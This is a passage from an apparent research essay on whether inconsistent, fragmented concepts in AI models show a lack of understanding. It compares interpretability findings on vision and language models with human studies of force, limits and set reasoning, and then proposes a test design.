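Comparing a few formats can show that a concept's code differs between them, but it doesn't measure how fragmented the concept is overall. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) propose a score for this in *Do vision models know that three is three?* They measured it on 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of numbers, not on language models.

Their main example is the change from two to three in four kinds of image: dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. For each kind, they matched images of two with the most similar images of three, subtracted one representation from the other and averaged the differences. The average is a direction that represents the change from two to three. If a network has one concept of this change, the direction from the finger images should also describe the difference between images of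 two dots and three dots.

They tested every direction on every other kind of image, and compared the match with the match for random pairs of images. With m kinds of image there are m(m − 1) such tests. The fragmentation score is the share of them in which the direction does no better than chance:

fragmentation = (number of tests with p ≥ 0.05/m²) / (m(m − 1))

Here p is the probability of getting at least as good a match by chance if the direction does not carry over. Four kinds of image give 4 × 3 = 12 tests, and a test counts as a success only if p is below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. A network trained on labelled images failed eight of the 12 tests, for a score of 8/12, or about 0.67. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, failed none and scored 0. For the change from clean to dirty, the network trained on labelled images scored 11/12 and CLIP scored 1/12.

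A network can score 0 without having a single direction for the concept. In CLIP, directions for "two to three" matched new images of the same kind with a similarity of 0.51 to 0.74, but images of other kinds with only 0.08 to 0.29. The second range is above chance but far below what a shared direction would give. The score also depends on the number of images, since a weak match is easier to distinguish from chance in a larger sample. The score is better evidence that nothing carries over between kinds of images than that a concept is unified.

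Across all the networks and ten pairs of concepts, 99.1 per cent of tests within one kind of image succeeded, but only 52.2 per cent of tests between kinds did. The success rate between kinds ranged from 18 per cent for "dry to wet" to 99 per cent for "dog to horse", where the animal's shape gives a similar clue in photographs and drawings.

Networks with stronger directions within each kind of image also tended to have directions that carried over better to other kinds, with a positive rank correlation for every concept (0.38 to 0.89). This suggests that fragmentation is a matter of degree and that better representations may be less fragmented. Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other, and the trend may not hold for language models. Captions may also help CLIP in particular, because they use the same word for three fingers and three dots.

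### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic provides evidence against a single mechanism in language models. People learn one procedure for adding any two numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead found a "bag of heuristics" in four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. This is a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers.

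Researchers patched activations in Llama3-8B as it solved short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", to find the parts of the model that produce the answer. Most of the computation took place in the later multilayer perceptrons, where about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce the results. Many of these neurons responded to recognisable patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

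No single rule is enough to produce the answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180 and another boosts results that end in 8. Together they boost 158, 168 and 178 the most, and further rules can single out 158. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that the rule applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still solved most of these sums because other rules supported the right answer.

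Slightly more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail when too few applied. The rules' combined support for the right answer was weaker on the failed sums. The model therefore fails on those sums because many small contributions add up to too little, not because it lacks a rule for them.

Whether this is fragmentation depends on how one describes it. Each rule covers only some cases, and about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation are important only for that one. But the rules all contribute to one total, and a method that narrows down the size of the answer and its last digit can be general even if no single neuron carries it out. Nikankin and colleagues reject this reading because the method, unlike a true algorithm, does not work for all sums. They acknowledge that their categories came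 from patterns people could recognise, which may have influenced what they found. Their models treated numbers up to a certain size as single tokens, which makes it hard to work digit by digit, and had to answer without writing out any steps.

### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues argue that such results reflect a general tendency, which they describe in their fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background. They compare a network with these flaws to a badly written program in which someone has copied the same function into many files with small differences. Their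 ideal is a network that represents each concept once and keeps different concepts separate.

They expect ordinary training towards a fixed goal to produce fractured representations, because it rewards the right output regardless of how the network produces it. A fractured network could do well where training data are plentiful and fail where they are scarce, because it would apply a general principle only in some areas. It would also learn inefficiently. If it had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and arithmetic in physics, improving one would not improve the other. The weaker results on unfamiliar grid puzzles fit the prediction about scarce data, but they could also be weaker because those puzzles are harder.

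The hypothesis is hard to test from a model's answers alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that signs of fracture in those answers can fade as models grow, while the fracture itself remains. Their copied skull likewise looks perfect even though the network that draws it is fractured. Their clearest internal evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures. They also checked whether a different choice of axes would reveal an orderly structure in those networks, but the disorder remained.

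Evidence from inside language models supports a weaker version of the hypothesis than the one about small networks. Function vectors are entangled with the format of the question, filter queries carry some information about position, and flags and filter heads are different mechanisms that do the same job. But a model that uses the same query to find a fruit in English, Hindi and Thai has not split its concept of "fruit" by language.

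### What redundancy does and does not show

A system with two mechanisms for the same job is redundant, but its concept is not necessarily fragmented. A person can check whether a name is on a guest list by reading the list or by remembering who was invited. Both processes apply the same idea of being on the list. In the earlier notation, both compute the same function f, and a concept is fragmented only if its mechanisms compute different functions.

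Flags and filter heads almost always lead to the same answer, at least for simple lists and clear categories. Sen Sharma and colleagues put the same 1,024 questions to Llama-3.3-70B with the question before and after the list, and it got 0.68 per cent wrong in each arrangement. Even if it never missed the same question twice, it would have been right in one arrangement and wrong in the other on only 1.36 per cent of questions. Flags and filter heads may well depend on the same knowledge about the items, because the model has to represent a peach as a fruit before either can use that fact.

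A small drop in accuracy after removing part of a model does not show that the part is irrelevant, because backup components can compensate for the loss. A large drop shows that the model needs the part, but not that the part contains the concept. Removing a head that writes the answer in the right form would also cause a large drop.

A single mechanism does not guarantee a correct concept. A model could use the same attention heads in every language and format and still wrongly treat a set as containing everything of the same kind as its members.

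Borderline items would better test whether two mechanisms share a concept. The experiments so far used items with an obvious category, for which even quite different standards would give the same answer. Suppose a model chooses "tomato" as the fruit in a list when the question comes first, but chooses nothing or something else when the question comes last, and does this consistently for many borderline items. The flags and the filter heads would then be applying different standards for what counts as a fruit.

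## Must a concept be unified to be understood? The comparison with people

If Llama-3.3-70B did judge tomatoes by one standard when the question came first and by another when it came last, its concept of fruit would be fragmented. It might still understand, at least in part, what fruit is. An argument from fragmentation to a lack of understanding needs a premise about understanding itself:

1. Anyone who understands a concept has one grasp of it, which governs every task that uses the concept.
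2. A system with one grasp of a concept gives the same answer to equivalent questions, apart from slips.
3. Language models give conflicting answers to equivalent questions, and the conflicts are too common or too patterned to be slips.
4. Therefore no single grasp governs the models' answers.
5. Therefore the models do not understand the concept.

The experiments on language models bear on premises 2 and 3. They can support the argument up to step 4, which is roughly where Hergert and colleagues stop. Step 5 also depends on premise 1, which is a claim about what understanding requires, so no test of a model can support it. Premise 1 seems plausible mainly because we suppose that people who understand something have a single idea of it. Research on how people learn physics and mathematics gives reasons to doubt that supposition.

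### Do learners have one idea of force?

Psychologists disagree about how children understand the physical world before they study physics. Stella Vosniadou and others hold that children have something like a theory, a small set of assumptions that they apply fairly consistently. Andrea diSessa holds that they have "knowledge in pieces", hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas, each of which comes to mind only in certain situations. A child should answer questions about force uniformly if Vosniadou is right, but if diSessa is right, the answers should change with the situation, even when a physicist would see no relevant difference.

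Ioannides and Vosniadou, in *The Changing Meanings of Force*, interviewed 105 children aged 4 to 15 at a school in Thessaloniki. They showed the children 27 drawings of moving and still objects of different sizes and asked which forces were acting on the objects. The younger children tended to think of force as something inside an object, related to its weight. Older children thought that a moving object acquires force from whoever pushed or pulled it. Lessons on Newton's laws mostly added gravity and pushes to this idea without replacing it. Since 88.6 per cent of the children used one of a few meanings consistently, most of them seemed to have a coherent but mistaken concept, like the person who gives every haiku a middle line of eight syllables.

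But the count depends on what qualifies as one meaning. The largest group, 24 of the 105 children, judged still objects by their size and moving objects by their motion. Ioannides and Vosniadou count this as a single consistent meaning of force because the two rules apply to different situations, but someone else could count it as two.

*Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* (diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly, 2004) repeated the study in a slightly different form with 30 children and teenagers in the United States, using ten sets of questions, each about a pair of situations. Only five of the 30 gave answers that fitted one of the meanings from the earlier study throughout. All five fitted a loose category called "gravity and other", which required little more than mentioning gravity every time. When the researchers allowed two mismatches out of ten and left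 out the preschoolers, still only ten of the remaining 21 gave answers that fitted any meaning.

The researchers also asked some questions more than once. Four of the 21 children changed their answer when asked the identical question about a rock on the ground again later in the interview. Only two changed their answer when the researchers asked about a "push or pull" instead of a "force". So the new wording had no visible effect beyond the children's ordinary inconsistency. Jiang and Zhai later made the same comparison with language models.

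The answers weren't random, though. When diSessa and colleagues compared all 30 patterns of answers, they found 11 pairs that were nearly the same. Random answers would have produced almost none. But if the children had shared seven meanings, there would have been at least 39, even if a tenth of the children had fitted none of the seven. The researchers estimate that their data contain 15 to 20 different patterns.

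Some of the inconsistencies were predictable. DiSessa and colleagues asked about a ball whirling on a string and a ball running round inside a circular tube. The physics is the same, but 12 of the 18 who answered said the forces were different, and those who named a stronger force always chose the string's. Another question involved a large block and a small block, one leaning against the other. The two blocks push on each other equally, but 13 of 19 changed their answer depending on which block was leaning. The researchers had expected this, because a leaning block seems to be doing something while the other merely holds it up.

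Both studies could be right about the children they tested. The second was small and in a different language, and its researchers ignored the children's explanations, which Ioannides and Vosniadou had used. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark et al., 2014) reviews similar studies in which the consistency of students' ideas about force varied from country to country, although Clark et al. found no difference between two Turkish cities. The results may also depend on what researchers ask for. DiSessa and colleagues cite work by Anderson and colleagues in which students' predictions about moving objects depended on the situation, while their explanations were fairly consistent. This resembles the gap between how a language model defines a concept and how it uses it.

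DiSessa and colleagues also argue that "coherent" and "fragmented" are poorly defined. If one person has many ideas about motion that follow logically from one another, and another has only a few, linked by loose analogies, it isn't clear whose view is more coherent. Nor is it clear who decides when two situations are the same. A physicist treats the string and the tube as one case, but most of the children treated them as two. Conversely, many people think that a pair of scales and a person's karma can both be out of balance, whereas the physicist's idea of balance applies only to the scales. Each way of thinking looks fragmented from the other's standpoint. This is less of a problem for set membership, where the definition determines which questions are equivalent. But it is a reason for caution about the grid puzzles, because models may group them by operation instead of by the benchmark's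 concepts.

Someone who accepts premise 1 can reply that these children didn't understand force. None of the high school students had taken a physics class, and we might expect people's ideas to be fragmented before they learn a subject. A fairer test of the premise would use people who have studied the concept and can use it.

### Students who know the definition

Tall and Vinner (1981) studied university mathematics students. In *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics*, they distinguish the concept definition, the words that specify a concept, from the concept image, which is everything else a person associates with it, such as pictures, examples and procedures. Only part of the image is active at any time, so two parts can contradict each other for years without the person noticing.

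They asked 36 new students for the limit of this sum as the number of terms grows:

1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + 9/1000 + …

They also asked whether 0.999…, with nines that go on forever, equals 1 or is just less than 1. The sum is 1 + 0.999…, so anyone who says that its limit is 2 should also say that 0.999… equals 1. But 14 of the students answered that the limit was 2 and that 0.999… was less than 1. When a later test instead asked the students to write several decimals as fractions, including 0.333… and 0.999…, 13 of those 14 said that 0.999… was equal to 1.

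More experienced students also relied on the image. The formal definition of a limit says that f(x) has the limit b at a if f(x) can be kept as close to b as we like by taking x close enough to a, but not equal to it. When 70 first-year students with high marks in school mathematics tried to define a limit, only four gave a correct formal definition. Most thought of it in terms of movement, with f(x) getting closer and closer to b. Two years later, when they had been using the formal definition in their course, Tall and Vinner asked 22 of them whether the following statement was true:

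If f(x) → b as x → a, and g(y) → c as y → b, then g(f(x)) → c as x → a.

Twenty-one said it was true and refused to change their minds when pressed, but it is false. Let f(x) = 0 for every x, and let g(y) = 0 for every y except 0, where g(0) = 1. Then f(x) approaches 0 as x approaches 0, and g(y) approaches 0 as y approaches 0, because a limit does not depend on the value at the point itself. But f(x) is always 0, so g(f(x)) is always 1. This possibility is easy to miss when you picture one quantity moving towards another, which in turn moves towards a third.

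Mathematics teachers know the general pattern well. *Different views*, an article on how students think about functions, cites several studies in which people used contradictory parts of a concept image in different contexts, which it calls compartmentalisation. It also cites research in which students' definitions differed considerably from the images they reasoned with. If this is common, a correct definition is weaker evidence that a person understands a concept than Mancoridis and colleagues assume.

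It is natural to say that the 21 students understood limits incompletely. They had spent two years using limits and could presumably solve many problems, so it would be odd to say they had no understanding of them. Premise 1 does not allow for incomplete understanding, so keeping it would mean accepting that most people lack most of the concepts they use.

### How people reason about sets

The closest human evidence on set membership concerns general statements, not lists. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *A mental model theory of set membership*, gave 21 people without training in logic a series of short problems. Each had one premise about a person and another about everyone in a group, and the participants had to type what followed, if anything. The study used various occupations, but one pair is enough to show four of its eight kinds of problem:

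| First premise | Second premise | What follows | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel is a baker | All bakers are soldiers | Rachel is a soldier | 95% |
| Rachel is not a soldier | All bakers are soldiers | Rachel is not a baker | 90% |
| Rachel is not a baker | All bakers are soldiers | Nothing | 50% |
| Rachel is a soldier | All bakers are soldiers | Nothing | 47% |

Khemlani and colleagues propose that people use a single method for all the problems and make errors because they often stop too early. On their theory, people imagine a small group that fits the premises and read off a conclusion. That conclusion is correct in the easy problems. In the hard ones, people have to look for a second group that also fits the premises but contradicts the conclusion, such as one that includes a soldier who doesn't bake.

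The paper's text reports average accuracy of 92 per cent on the easy problems and 51 per cent on the hard ones, though the figures in its table for the four hard kinds average about 62 per cent. The right answer to every hard problem was that nothing follows, and people may simply have been reluctant to say so. Models showed a similar pattern in *SetLexSem Challenge*, where they did much worse on empty intersections.

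If the explanation is right, people have a coherent method and apply it imperfectly, as models do on the coherent-core view. But these problems are harder than finding a word in a list, so we can't infer from them how well people would do on the questions about suits. People's difficulty with sets can also be the reverse of a potemkin. Trainee mathematics teachers, for example, may find it easier to give an example of a set than to define one.

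People also make mistakes with simple rules they know well. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the psychologist Gary Lupyan reported that some educated adults classified 798 as an odd number. Such errors occurred even without time pressure and among people who could state the rule. The odd digits 7 and 9 may have misled them, although only the last digit matters. A person who defines "odd" correctly and then calls 798 odd has produced what Mancoridis and colleagues, writing about models, call a potemkin.

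### When meaning interferes with logic

People, like models, let meaning influence judgements that should depend only on form. Psychologists call this a content effect. For example, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. One such argument is that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because cows also need water and are not flowers.

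Another example is the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. In one version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. People find this difficult, but they do much better when the cards describe drinkers and the rule is about the legal drinking age, although the logic is the same.

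Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models. The models were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logical answer than when it conflicted with that answer. They also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer.

These results remove one reason for thinking that models don't understand logic. If people who can reason sometimes let meaning override form, the same kind of error doesn't show that a model can't reason. Millière and Buckner suggest a mixed-mechanism view of people, in which human concepts support both associations tied to particular content and rules that apply regardless of content.

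But similar errors can have different causes, and people's difficulties with arguments don't show that they would have trouble with lists. The puzzle about roses requires someone to ignore what they know about the world while working out what follows, whereas finding East in a list of three suits only requires them to look at the list.

### Divided minds and several kinds of concept

Philosophers have also asked how a person can hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, since in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said his beliefs were divided into fragments. Each fragment was consistent and guided him in some situations, but the fragments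 were never all active at once. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by asking what information a person can use for what purpose. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but can immediately confirm that "dreamt" does. The person has the information, but can more easily use it to check an answer than to find one. Language models show a similar gap between producing an answer and confirming it.

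Beliefs can be fragmented even when the concepts in them are not. Lewis was confused about a street, but he knew what "parallel" meant, and this knowledge allowed him to see the problem. Similarly, a model could give conflicting answers about whether East is in a list and still have a sound concept of membership. It is harder to explain a pattern of errors that changes with the format of the question this way, because the conflict is then about how to apply the concept in general rather than about one fact.

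Requiring complete consistency before we credit anyone with a belief would also be too strict. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that an internal state in a model counts as similar to a belief only if it tends to be accurate, is consistent with related states, can be read by the same method across subjects, and is used by the model. If the consistency requirement allowed no exceptions, Lewis would have had no belief about Nassau Street.

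Edouard Machery goes further in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) and argues that the word "concept" covers several kinds of mental representation. These include prototypes, which record the typical features of a category, sets of remembered examples, and theories that explain why things belong together. A person may have all three for fish and get conflicting answers about whales, which look like typical fish but are mammals according to the theory. Machery thinks these representations have so little in common that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". Others reply that the representations could be linked parts of a single concept.

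If Machery is right, people have no unified concept of fish for premise 1 to describe. If his critics are right, unity means that the parts are suitably connected, and the premise has to say what connection is enough. The example of the whale suggests an answer. An adult who knows some biology may think "fish" on seeing a whale, but will let the theory settle the matter. Similarly, someone who calls 798 odd will accept the correction once they look at the last digit. This leads to a weaker version of the premise:

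1*. Anyone who understands a concept can recognise when two of their uses of it conflict, and can work out which one to correct.

The weaker premise allows a person to have several ways of using a concept, as long as they can make those uses consistent. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's point that people can notice a shortcut and overrule it. But under this premise, contradictory answers are no longer enough to show that a model lacks understanding. One would also have to show that the model can't recognise and resolve the contradiction.

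### Are people different where it matters?

Someone who thinks the comparison makes models look better than they are can point to three differences. People don't fail on a list of four words in front of them, they can repair a contradiction when they see it, and their mistakes are predictable. All three are plausible, but researchers have measured some much more thoroughly than others.

The claim about short lists is an assumption, because Hergert and colleagues gave their questions only to language models. A careful person would probably get nearly all of them right, but so did the models. Nobody knows whether people would do better than the best model. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong about once in 930 questions. To be 95 per cent confident that people make errors less often than that, researchers would need roughly 2,800 correct answers in a row. People would get tired or press the wrong button long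 before then. In the study by Khemlani and colleagues, participants got even the easiest problem wrong about 5 per cent of the time, although typing a conclusion to a logic problem is harder than answering "yes" or "no".

It is more plausible that people's errors would have a different cause. We expect a person to miss a word because their attention wandered, not because Clubs and Spades swapped places. This is also an assumption, but a small experiment could check it, because it concerns the pattern of errors rather than how rare they are.

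Direct evidence shows that people can repair contradictions but often don't. Some students in Tall and Vinner's study noticed a conflict when they had to write 0.333… and 0.999… as fractions. One multiplied 1/3 by 3 and wrote "rubbish" as the answer. Another crossed out "no fraction". They could see that something was wrong, but they didn't know what to change. Four other students had decided that a sequence could never reach its limit. When Tall and Vinner showed them a sequence in which every other term was equal to the limit, the students insisted that it was two sequences.

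A person can also agree that two cases are alike and still treat them differently. DiSessa and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Ranney in which people drew the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who let go. Twenty per cent drew matching paths. Even when people said the two situations were fundamentally similar, their drawings matched only 31 per cent of the time.

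Ragni, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *The evaluation of the consistency of quantified assertions*, propose that people check statements for consistency by trying to imagine one situation in which all of them are true, and judge them inconsistent if they can't. This requires having the statements in mind together, which fits what Lewis said about the railway and what Tall and Vinner say about concept images. People therefore have the ability that premise 1* requires, but they use it only when something brings the conflicting ideas together, and even then they sometimes miss the conflict.

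The set-membership experiment asked each question in a separate run, so when Llama-3.3-70B answered the second question about East, it had no access to its first answer. A person who took both questions in one sitting could remember the earlier answer and repeat it. Some of the children in the study of force said they had already answered a question. Part of people's apparent consistency may therefore come from memory rather than from a more unified concept.

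Mancoridis and colleagues also used separate queries to ask models to judge their own examples, which is different from asking them to compare two conflicting answers. If Claude had been revising its work when it rejected its own correct answer about third cousins, it might have replaced that answer with a wrong one.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent after two rounds of reviewing its own solutions. That result is old, and the models of the time had no training in long written reasoning. GPT-5.4 was far more consistent on the puzzles about people in a line when it could reason first, which may be partly because it caught its own mistakes. The puzzles measured only the final answers, so they don't show whether it did.

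Reading a model's written reasoning would not settle the question either. A model might write that two of its statements conflict and then correct one of them, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right. Some models even did better after training on reasoning that was invalid or made no sense. A better sign of repair would be the model correcting the statement that was wrong and carrying the correction over to new questions.

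Researchers have more evidence about how predictable people's errors are. Khemlani and colleagues turned their theory into a computer program, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in accuracy across the eight kinds of problem. The program's one relevant adjustable number was the probability that it looks for a second arrangement. They set this to 0.58 because that value best fit the same answers they were trying to explain, so the program's success is less impressive than predicting new results would be. DiSessa and colleagues did predict new results with the string and the leaning blocks, but they also found many individual patterns that no simple theory covered.

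Models' errors follow some patterns too, but it seems hard to predict which wording will lead which model to make mistakes. People also differ from one another, and no study described so far has compared people and models on the same questions. The claim that people are more predictable is therefore based on comparing results from different tasks.

### Unreliable, partial, unlike ours or absent

The comparison with people affects some criticisms of language models more than others, but it does not excuse unreliability. A model that gives two conflicting answers to the same question about a list is wrong in one of them, and the consequences for anyone relying on it are the same whether or not people make similar mistakes. Supporting this criticism requires a measured error rate for the model on that kind of question, but no theory of concepts.

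A model's understanding of a concept is partial if it uses the concept correctly in only some range of cases and fails outside that range because its grasp of the concept is flawed. We would say something similar of the students who could work with limits but believed a false theorem about them. A model that can state a rule and follow it in writing, but breaks it when it has to answer at once, may be in a similar position. But if it failed only because it misread the question or had no room to write out its reasoning, its understanding of the concept could be complete.

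A model's score, high or low, can't settle whether its understanding is unlike a human's. The children changed their ideas of force between situations that look different, such as a string and a tube, but replacing "force" with "push or pull" had little effect on them. Models sometimes change their answers when a word is replaced with a synonym or a list is reordered. This suggests that people and models are sensitive to different things, but only a test that gave both the same questions could establish it. A different kind of understanding need not be worse, but it would mean that we can't rely on our experience with people to guess where a model will fail.

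Fragmentation gives the least support to the strongest claim, that models have no understanding at all. Arguing from fragmentation to that claim requires the strict version of premise 1, which would also deny understanding to many people who have studied a subject for years. Millière and Buckner discuss other philosophical arguments for the claim. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because nothing in its training connects them to the world. On Paul Boghossian's account, people reason only if they take their premises to support their conclusion, which may require beliefs that models don't have. These arguments are controversial, but they don't depend on models being inconsistent, so they would apply equally to a model that answered all 8.7 million questions about sets correctly.

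## How to design a test that could decide between the views

Hergert and colleagues left it to later researchers to look inside the models and to test people on questions about sets. A study that did both could keep most of their design but would have to change the parts that allowed several explanations of their results.

### Decide in advance what should change the answer

Researchers should begin by listing which changes to a question must leave the answer the same and which must alter it. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, express each requirement as a rule, which for two inputs is:

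Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the model's answers. If the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the relation Rₒ must hold between the answers. For example, if x₂ lists the same words as x₁ in a different order, the two answers must be equal. The next table applies the method to one question about sets.

| Change to "Is Hearts in {Hearts, Clubs, Spades}?" | Right answer afterwards |
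|---|---|
| Reorder or repeat the listed words | Yes |
| Use bullet points, French or Python | Yes |
| Replace Hearts with "pond" in the question and the list | Yes |
| Replace Hearts with "pond" in the list only | No |
| Ask whether Hearts is missing from the set | No |

The last two rows are essential because a program that always said "yes" would pass any test made up only of rules that require the answer to stay the same. That was the most common requirement among the 191 rules Cho and colleagues collected from earlier research.

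A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In about 27 per cent of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran on three models, the answers satisfied the rule although the answer to the original question was wrong. Researchers should therefore report two scores, one for accuracy and one for agreement between answers to equivalent questions.

### Check the questions, then combine every feature

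An apparent contradiction may come from a bad question. When Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand, only 62 per cent were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the text too much or too little. One program, for instance, misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which readers might not recognise.

Mathematical rules are safer because any violation is an error. For example, a number and its negative must have the same square. Reordering a set never changes its members either, but the wording of a question about the set can still be ambiguous. If a question asks whether the "string" molars is in a list that includes premolars, it's unclear whether part of a word counts. Several people should therefore answer every question without a time limit and explain how they understood it. Researchers should rewrite questions that people understood in different ways. They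 should keep questions that people understood but got wrong, because dropping them would make people look more reliable than they are.

The lists also need to be the same length. The original experiment used four-word lists for questions about listed words and three-word lists for questions about removed words, so length could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of error. Replacing the removed word with another would keep every list at four words.

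The test might start with 50 sets of four related words, such as fruits or tools. Researchers could then shuffle the same 200 words into 50 mixed sets. Since each word would appear in one set of each type, differences in results between the two types could not come from some words being longer or rarer than others. Each set would have two questions about listed words and two about absent ones, so half the right answers would be "yes". One of the absent words would be related to a word on the list.

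Every set should appear in every order and every wording. If some orders appeared only in English and others only in Python, nobody could separate the effect of order from the effect of format. With eight wordings, some in English, some in another language and some in Python, the total is:

100 sets × 4 questions × 24 orders × 8 wordings = 76,800 questions

Hergert and colleagues asked each model far more questions, an average of almost 400,000 per set, but they covered only 22 sets. Because errors cluster on particular words, adding more sets would be more informative than asking more questions about the same sets.

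### Measure randomness, reasoning and human error

The test should ask the model each question several times in the same words. The program running the model must choose words at random according to their probabilities, instead of always picking the most probable one. Tan and colleagues generated 15 answers this way for each question that a model had got wrong, and counted an error as consistent only if all 15 matched the original answer.

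Researchers should also repeat the questions that the model got right. Cho and colleagues ran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times, and 28 per cent failed in all ten runs. They did not rerun the tests that had passed, so the results don't show how many of those passed by luck. Repeating every question would also let researchers separate the effect of order from randomness, as Jiang and Zhai did with puzzles about people in a line.

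The model should answer both with and without written reasoning. If reasoning removes the errors in every format, the model probably had a usable rule but could not apply it immediately. If reasoning removes the errors in English but not in Python, the two formats may not share a rule. Asking all 76,800 questions five times under both conditions requires 768,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number Hergert and colleagues collected from each model.

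A human group should answer a sample of the same questions. With unlimited time, people would make too few errors to compare, so some questions need a time limit. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used results from an object-recognition experiment in which people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Giving people a brief look at a list roughly corresponds to making a model answer without reasoning, and giving them unlimited time roughly corresponds to letting it write out its steps. Researchers should put equivalent questions in separate sessions so that people can't repeat an answer they remember.

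Researchers should retest people on the questions they got wrong and analyse their errors in the same way as the models' errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that individual people's errors in everyday reasoning were too consistent for inattention or guessing to explain them fully, and that changing a single word could make both people and models more or less accurate.

### Ask questions that a word search can't answer

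A simple program could answer all the questions so far by looking for a matching word, but it couldn't identify {Hearts, Clubs} and {Clubs, Hearts} as the same set. A better test would include questions about other consequences of the concept.

| Question | Right answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is {pond, belt} the same set as {belt, pond}? | Yes | Tests whether order matters to the identity of a set |
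| Is {pond, pond} the same set as {pond}? | Yes | Tests whether repetition matters |
| Is {pond} a member of {{pond}}? | Yes | Tests whether a set can itself be an element |
| Is pond a member of {{pond}}? | No | Catches a model that only looks for the word |
| Every member of A is in B. Pond is in A. Is pond in B? | Yes | Requires an inference, because B has no list to search |
| Every member of A is in B. Pond is in B. Is pond in A? | Can't tell | Catches a model that reverses the inference |
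| In a "bag", repetition counts but order doesn't. Is the bag (pond, pond) the same as the bag (pond)? | No | Tests whether the model can follow a new rule |

The definition of membership implies that pond is not a member of {{pond}}, because that set's only element is {pond}, and a word is not the same thing as the set containing it. A model that treats the question as one about text would find "pond" inside the brackets and answer "yes".

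The questions about A and B test a different pattern, in which A is a subset of B, so anything in A is also in B. This need not hold when one set is an element of another. For example, pond is in {pond}, and {pond} is in {{pond}}, but pond is not in {{pond}}. A model with only a vague idea that anything inside something else is "in" it would get the subset right and the nested set wrong.

The bag question tests whether the model can change one part of a rule and keep the rest. Listing pond twice gives one element in a set but two in a bag, so a model that always treats repetition the same way will get at least one of them wrong. Mathematicians use the word "bag" (or "multiset") for this kind of collection, and a model has probably read about them, so researchers should repeat the question with an invented name. They should also explain the brackets to everyone beforehand, because someone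 who has never seen {{pond}} might understand sets and still not know what it means.

Some of these questions should require answers other than "yes" or "no", so that a general tendency to agree doesn't help the model answer correctly. For example, a model could count the elements of {pond, pond, belt}, write the same set in a different way, or choose the one list out of four that names a different set.

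### Score each part of the concept

One overall score for these questions would hide which part of the concept caused the errors. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) shows how much a more detailed score can reveal. It uses invented concepts based on attributes with low, medium and high levels. For example, an object might belong if its second attribute is high and its fifth is low. Each object had seven or eight attributes, at most four of which mattered. Four models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, then classified new objects and separately stated the rule.

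The models classified 67 to 83 per cent of new objects correctly. Their stated rules, applied to the same objects, were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Scoring the parts of each rule showed that the models erred mainly by including too much. They named about seven attributes on average, almost everything they had seen. Scoring each rule only as right or wrong would have shown little more than that nearly all of them were wrong.

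The researchers also trained a smaller model to state the rules. When trained on that task alone, it stated 96 per cent of the rules correctly, but its classifications fell to the level of guessing. When trained on both tasks together, it got 97 per cent of the rules and 98 per cent of the classifications right. Stating a rule and using it can therefore be separate abilities, although the model trained only on rules may also have become less likely to answer with a classification.

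A test on sets should separately score how a model handles order, repetition, meaning, nesting and inference from subsets. If a model fails only on repetition, and does so in every format, it probably has a coherent but mistaken concept. The pattern would be more fragmented if the model correctly ignored repetition in Python but not in English.

*Beyond Prediction* also takes the useful precaution of using examples that fit only one concept, so that ambiguous evidence cannot lead to a wrong rule. If a model has to learn about bags from examples, some of them must contain repeated items. Otherwise the rules for sets and bags fit equally well, and choosing the set rule is not an error.

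### Two models with the same accuracy

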